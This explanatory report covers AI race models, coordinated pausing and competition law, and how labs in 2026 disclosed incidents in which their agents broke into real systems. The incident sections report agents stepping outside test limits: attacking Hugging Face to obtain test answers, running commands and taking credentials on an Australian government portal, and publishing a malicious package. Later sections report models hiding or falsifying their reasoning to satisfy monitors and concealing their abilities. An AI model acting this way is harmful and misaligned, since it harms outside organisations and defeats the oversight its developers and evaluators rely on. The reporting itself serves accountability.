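Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing safety just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also roughly s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher level of safety than that without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance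 of disaster is 80%. With the same enmity and a lead of 1, the leader can be completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team will assume that it is probably ahead and take more precautions, even if a rival is close behind. A weak team will take fewer precautions to try to catch up, but it can win only if the others are weak too. If teams don't know even their own capability, none can tell that it is weak enough to need to take that risk.

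For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The last row shows that sharing information can help even in this model when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with skipping precautions. The zeros are less relevant to AI companies in 2026 because they know a good deal about their own models.

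The result also depends on strong assumptions. The highest score always wins, however small the lead. Only the winner's precautions matter, so a losing team's AI can't cause a disaster. Teams choose their safety levels once and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use agreements to escape the most dangerous races, and they warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust those agreements would need.

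*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. It models two states instead of several teams, and a state that leads by d in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). Here m, called "decisiveness", measures how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's chance of winning is 55% if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

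Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the rivals are hostile and decisiveness (m), the degree to which a small lead guarantees victory, is high. In their plotted example, with enmity of 0.9, the two are equally dangerous when m is about 6, and public knowledge is safer below that. Public knowledge leads rivals that are far apart to compete less, but it leads close rivals to cut precautions to get ahead. When a small lead no longer guarantees victory, close rivals gain less by cutting precautions, so the reduced competition between distant rivals matters more. The paper also finds that states are at least as safe when they know no one's capability as when each knows only its own.

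The race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions also affect the risk, because each side bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. This assumption may fit AI better, since a second-placed lab's agents can also break into other companies' systems.

People disagree about whether AI is a decisive race. Several companies sell competing models, so a small lead hasn't let one of them take the whole market. But if AI systems start to build their successors, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If the race is decisive, it would be dangerous for the US companies to know that they are close.

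Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but showed no evidence. American officials, who already thought they were behind, built missiles rapidly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the US had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 was a real demonstration by a close rival, and it also made the US speed up. Cases chosen to illustrate a model don't test it, but the missile case shows how an impressive claim without a measurement can lead a rival to assume the worst.

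### Disclosing capability and disclosing restraint

In the assurance game, a lab discloses what it has stopped doing, whereas in the race models it discloses how capable it is. A developer could therefore accept both arguments and publish the dates of a pause without publishing the paused model's test scores.

It is difficult for a lab to disclose a pause without also revealing something about its model's capabilities. In August, OpenAI announced that it was restricting work on Astra because the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. Rivals learned that OpenAI was slowing down and that it had an unusually strong model. They could see this as a reason to slow down too or as a chance to catch up. OpenAI could have used a code name and given only the stage and dates of the pause, but hospitals and software makers needed to know about the capability.

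Some agreements also need information about capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other tests, that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own results. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the scores, where lower means better prediction of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

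Pachocki wrote that competitors would get "a clearer picture of where we stand" but that shared safety measures were more urgent. This is the trade-off in the race models, and he accepted it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for sharing the data despite the real disadvantage to itself. That disadvantage may be limited because OpenAI calculated the figures on its internal code, so rivals can't easily place their own models on the same scale. This also makes the figures less useful for setting a common limit. Do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date, so other developers had no specific offer to accept.

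### Coordinated pausing and competition law

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) describes how one lab's discovery could lead every lab to pause. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research. The developer or a third party then notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.

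During the pause, the first developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds, which could be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause. Alaga and Schuett leave open where to set these thresholds and how similar a model has to be. Their four versions differ mainly in who runs the scheme, which also affects the legal risk that Felstead sees in each:

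| Version | Who notifies rivals | Who decides when work resumes | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developer, by publishing results | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Developer | Developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Lower than for an agreement, but real |
| Legal requirement | Regulator | Regulator | Low |

The scheme would address the main danger in the race models. A notice that a rival's model has failed a test reveals something about its capability, which on its own might make a lab hurry. Under the scheme, the lab would have to stop when it received the notice. But this works only if labs comply, and some would be tempted to abuse the scheme. A lab that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might try to trigger one to keep its position. A lab could also keep improving its methods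 during a pause and make a sudden jump afterwards.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a joint pause. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it. Felstead argues that a joint pause might look like such an agreement. Commitments, notices, checks and penalties would make the pause more effective, but they would also help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

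A court might look at the companies' reasons instead, but it might not accept safety as a good one. The US Supreme Court has rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Even a company with a good case might not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages. In the EU, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union could cause similar problems.

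Public disclosure is attractive partly because a company can announce its own pause without making an agreement with a competitor. This makes it the legally safest version of the scheme, but it also gives rivals the least assurance. Alaga and Schuett prefer a mutual auditor for now and a legal requirement eventually. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey it aren't conspiring. In the meantime, he wants US competition authorities to explain when they would weigh a pause's benefits. The authorities have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on how competitors may work together.

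### Anthropic's conditional pledges and the July letter

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February, when it published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If it has a significant lead over its competitors, Anthropic will delay its work as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead. It no longer promises to stop if it isn't far enough ahead.

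Pausing only with a long lead makes sense for one company, because it gives up less by pausing alone when it is far ahead. It would work badly as a rule for the whole industry, because no lab would have to pause when the leaders were close together, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the most danger. Anthropic also needs to know how strong its rivals' unreleased models are before it can say how large its lead is.

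In June, Anthropic said in its essay on AI that builds itself that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. In a close race, this offer suits an assurance game because Anthropic wouldn't have to pause alone. But it would need a way to check its rivals, and Felstead notes that Anthropic says a credible pause also needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

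An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July. According to Axios, all the frontier AI companies signed it, which made it a poor way to tell cautious companies from the rest. If every company would sign regardless of its plans, q is 1, and a rival's estimate that started at 1/2 stays there. The letter could still have made it easier for executives to publicly discuss slowing down. By August, Axios reported that the companies had settled on the word "pacing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

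### How rivals responded from August to November

On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The following Tuesday, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Axios presented this as a public split in which OpenAI was, unusually, the more cautious company.

The companies were probably acting more alike than they appeared in public, because OpenAI's pause very likely overlapped with Anthropic's July halt to some RL, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed. In the simple version of the assurance game, silence means that a lab is racing, but a rival that relied on public statements in this case would have underestimated Anthropic's restraint. An announcement in July would have corrected that mistake, though it might not have persuaded anyone to pause for longer.

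The order of events also makes it hard to say that either company's pause caused the other's. OpenAI's pause probably began before Anthropic said it didn't need to pause, so it's unlikely to have been a response to that statement. OpenAI had several reasons of its own, including the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's results. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

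There is better evidence that news of an incident changed a competitor's behaviour. Anthropic has said that events at OpenAI prompted the review in which it found that its own evaluation runs had unintended internet access. Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's mistake without OpenAI publishing a capability score or promising restraint. The same news may have contributed to Anthropic's halts, which also began in July, but the reason Anthropic gave was unauthorised actions by its own agents.

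OpenAI's most direct response to Anthropic came in September, when it promised to host embedded evaluators after Amodei had committed Anthropic to doing so. Judging by the order and content of the two pledges, Anthropic's probably influenced OpenAI's, at least in its timing. That supports what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's responsible practices. But OpenAI was under pressure after its own incidents and might have made a similar promise anyway. Both companies also promised access rather than a pause, and according to Mowshowitz, neither has fully kept its promise.

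Mowshowitz objects more broadly to Anthropic's strategy of trying to lead the field so that others will copy its good practices, because this also gives them a reason to race towards superintelligence. He points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent but thinks the leading company has more influence.

In a September policy statement, OpenAI also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and promised to work on them with other labs, with or without government support. Pachocki's proposal for common limits followed in November, eight days before Amodei published his legislative plan, so OpenAI wasn't simply copying that plan. According to The Vanguard USA, neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned another developer agreeing to the limits. The companies seem to have copied each other's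 proposals more readily than they have accepted a common limit.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next pretraining run or had already begun to. Google kept selling new models, so it looks like the clearest case of a rival carrying on. The releases don't show whether it sped up, slowed down or ignored the news when planning its next training run. It must have trained the four models earlier, and some of them probably came out before Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay on 26 October. To find out how Google responded, an evaluator would need to compare its training schedule from before that date with the one it followed afterwards.

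## What inconsistent disclosure costs evaluators, governments and affected organisations

When a model breaks into someone else's computer system, the incident has a date and a victim outside the company, so outsiders can work out how long the developer took to disclose it. This is much harder with a training pause. In 2026, models from at least four developers reached real systems during training or tests. In the table, "not reported" means that the company and press accounts cited below don't give the date.

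| Incident | When it happened | Developer found out | Affected organisation heard from developer | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September, from the Australian government |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July, from Anthropic |
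| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Not reported | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Before 18 September, from Meta |

### How each incident came out

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. When it posted its notice on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not who ran them or which model they used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it had already reported the attack to law enforcement. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and only then did OpenAI realise that both companies were investigating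 the same incident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the attackers. For most of the ten days before it told Hugging Face, OpenAI hadn't connected its own investigation to the attack, although the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* could give the impression that it was withholding the news.

OpenAI delayed reporting the Medicare breach. It found the breach in mid-August while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI's apology, *How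 we will do better for Australia* (2026), is dated 28 September.

Anthropic moved fastest once it started looking. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives 23 July as the start of the review. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July, but it hadn't yet managed to reach the third organisation.

Google's Gemini model breached three companies during a security test in May, but Google did not disclose this publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked. Irregular, which ran the test, told Google about the breaches at the end of July, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google says it detected them in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Asianet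 Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google told the three companies and US federal authorities. Google saw no need to tell the public because the model had stopped by itself and done no harm.

An evaluator can also be the first to disclose an incident. The UK's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during an AISI test, according to Axios. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

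### What victims couldn't check

Besides reading statistics on the Medicare portal, OpenAI's model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files, according to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. An agency that knows about a break-in can change the credentials, examine the new files and find out whether anyone else got in the same way. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had no reason to do any of this for 84 days. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

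At least one of the organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents waited even longer, for 88 days or more, since the earliest incidents date to April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything, although in the most serious case the model had taken credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data.

OpenAI took about 58 days to notice the Medicare breach and about 26 more to warn Australia by email. Anthropic took at least 85 days to notice its earliest incident and three more to send its notices. A rule requiring developers to warn victims within 72 hours of discovery would have brought Australia's warning forward by about three weeks. It would not have helped Anthropic's victims, who could have been warned sooner only if Anthropic had looked for incidents earlier.

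Reviewing evaluation data sooner isn't easy. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced more data than its staff could keep up with, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Anthropic has acknowledged that monitoring its evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem earlier.

The number of victims a company reports also depends on how it counts them. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic counted one affected organisation, a security company whose credentials the model had taken, and did not describe the owners of the other 14 systems. It also warned the registry that had hosted the package, but those owners may never have learned that their systems ran it.

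By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. That total isn't limited to break-ins. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the four Australian bodies in OpenAI's September statement, the agents failed to get past access controls and downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. Because the total combines cases like this with cases like Medicare, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many were serious. Organisations that got a notice can act on it, but others that run the same software and were never visited by OpenAI's agents don't learn that they have the same weakness.

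### What evaluators couldn't test

Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet, so the tests did not measure what their designers intended. The same thing happened to Google in May, after Anthropic's first incidents. If Anthropic or Irregular had caught the problem in April, Irregular could have fixed it before Google's test.

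OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular says it notified the relevant labs in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google therefore probably learned of its own incidents at least partly because OpenAI had published an account of a different one.

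An undisclosed break-in can also make a test score misleading. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the cyber test they were taking. An evaluator who saw only a high score would have overestimated how well the models solved the problems and missed their more worrying ability to break out of a closed environment.

Evaluators often can't examine the models involved. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. The Medicare breach involved an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. Google said only that its incidents didn't involve its newest model, so outside testers can't tell which version of Gemini to examine.

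METR and Redwood Research saw far more than most outsiders, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That window was sensible for explaining one attack, but it excluded the Medicare breach of 18 June. When their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, OpenAI had known about the breach for about ten days, and Services Australia would not hear of it for another fifteen. Anyone who read the analysis as a full account of what OpenAI's agents had done that summer would have been badly wrong.

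Until then, Hugging Face, the victim of the hack, had published more about it than OpenAI, the developer. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's technical reconstruction of 27 July with OpenAI's update. Industry executives had been asking OpenAI for details since the week of the announcement. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timeline, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

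### What governments didn't know

On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack. About two weeks later, it found the Medicare breach. People can disagree about whether breaking into a single portal is as severe as compromising a whole platform, but an Australian official who relied on the July statement in early September would have had no indication that an OpenAI model had run commands on a government system.

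Australia was making AI policy at the time, and Albanese had announced a new office earlier in the year to coordinate the country's oversight of AI. The information he lacked also had a practical use. At the hearing, Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites from AI agents, and that advice would have been useful to them in August.

Even after sending its notice, OpenAI hadn't told ministers directly. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which he called a mistake.

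In the United States, Google's notice to federal authorities didn't help legislators or state officials who hadn't seen it. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared six days before Google's incidents became public, so the first debates about the essay didn't cover those incidents.

### What changed afterwards

The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches. It is also reviewing its own IT systems and considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law and whether to introduce a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told a parliamentary committee that they would welcome such a duty. The committee's inquiry covers AI more broadly, including copyright, so it doesn't show that the breaches prompted it.

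Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected organisations immediately, even if it doesn't fully understand what happened. The week before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited real-time monitoring of models in training, which means the company had also improved its detection. OpenAI is also reviewing agent activity back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Australian outcry can't explain everything OpenAI did, because the company published an incident reporting framework with six previously undisclosed examples of misalignment on 16 September, a week before Albanese spoke.

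Evaluators' terms improved in some cases. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include every transcript and some access to the models involved, whereas OpenAI had offered a single week. In October, according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes, which is about as close as they came to complaining publicly.

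On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy human monitors.

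These sources are anonymous, some are outside the companies, and Mills gives no figure for how many employees share their view. Their claim about hidden reasoning goes further than OpenAI's published tests, in which Astra concealed its abilities after OpenAI told it to. Outsiders can't check the claim for models that have no system card. According to Mills, people at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models entirely internal, which would make outside checks even harder. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

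Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Sworn testimony would be easier to assess than anonymous quotations, and a committee could ask the employees which models they meant.

There is little evidence on what late disclosure did to public trust. In August, a JWS Research survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% felt conflicted and 10% were unsure. But it covered attitudes to AI rather than to AI companies, and it took place before Australians heard about the Medicare breach. To measure any damage, a pollster would have to ask comparable samples, before and after 23 September, whether they trusted developers to report such incidents.

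### Which developers have the better record

No company in the table was consistently good or bad at disclosure. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but took almost four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare incident. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins and the halt to its cyber evaluations within a week of finding the break-ins, but didn't disclose until 31 August that it had also paused some training. Google took about seven weeks to disclose its lapse, and did so only after a newspaper asked about it. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few labs that hadn't disclosed a lapse. Meta disclosed one before Google did, but its speed can't be judged without dates.

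Press accounts of these incidents don't mention xAI or the leading Chinese developers. That could mean that their models never reached a real system, that nobody checked, or that the companies found something and didn't disclose it. Anthropic had to review 141,006 evaluation runs to find the six in which its models broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500, so a company that hasn't made a similar search can't know that its models haven't done the same. As in Ronald Dye's model, a company that withholds bad news can be mistaken for one that has no news. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, gave Australia a more useful denial when he testified that the company had looked for unauthorised access to government systems there and found none.

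The 2025 assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks grades their written commitments, so it doesn't show how they compare on incident reporting. A company could score well and still take a month to warn a victim. A fairer index of incident reporting would score how thoroughly a company searches its records, then how quickly it tells the people affected and the public.

### Whether the delays were justified

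Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. The Hugging Face case shows why a company might want to wait. Hugging Face later had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted and which datasets it involved, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It also had to correct what it had written about the role of third parties. An organisation wrongly included in such an account can be harmed before the correction comes.

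The first notice was still reasonable, despite these corrections. Hugging Face said it was still assessing the damage and advised users to replace their access tokens, which was good advice whoever the attacker was. Dubach thinks the level of certainty was right for a first notice. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

A short delay in publishing can also protect people. OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, while testing its defences before 1 October, and announced it on 23 October. Brotli's maintainers have since released fixed versions. If OpenAI had published the flaw immediately, attackers could have used it against anyone who ran the software. Anthropic also held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. In Australia, 13 days passed between OpenAI's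 email and Albanese's announcement, which gave Services Australia some time to secure the portal.

All of these are reasons to tell the public later, but poor reasons to delay a private message to the victim, who is best placed to fix the problem and can cope with a few errors in the first account. OpenAI's 26 days of silence towards Services Australia are therefore harder to defend than Google's seven weeks of public silence, if Google told the three companies promptly, which it hasn't shown.

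Google compared its incidents to a "bug bounty", a scheme in which a company pays researchers to find flaws in its systems and report them privately. The comparison fits the private reporting, but the three affected companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, objected that the larger problem was models going out of bounds and carrying out real attacks. Other developers and governments have an interest in knowing how often that happens, even when the model stops by itself. In August, Google could have told them about its incidents without naming a victim.
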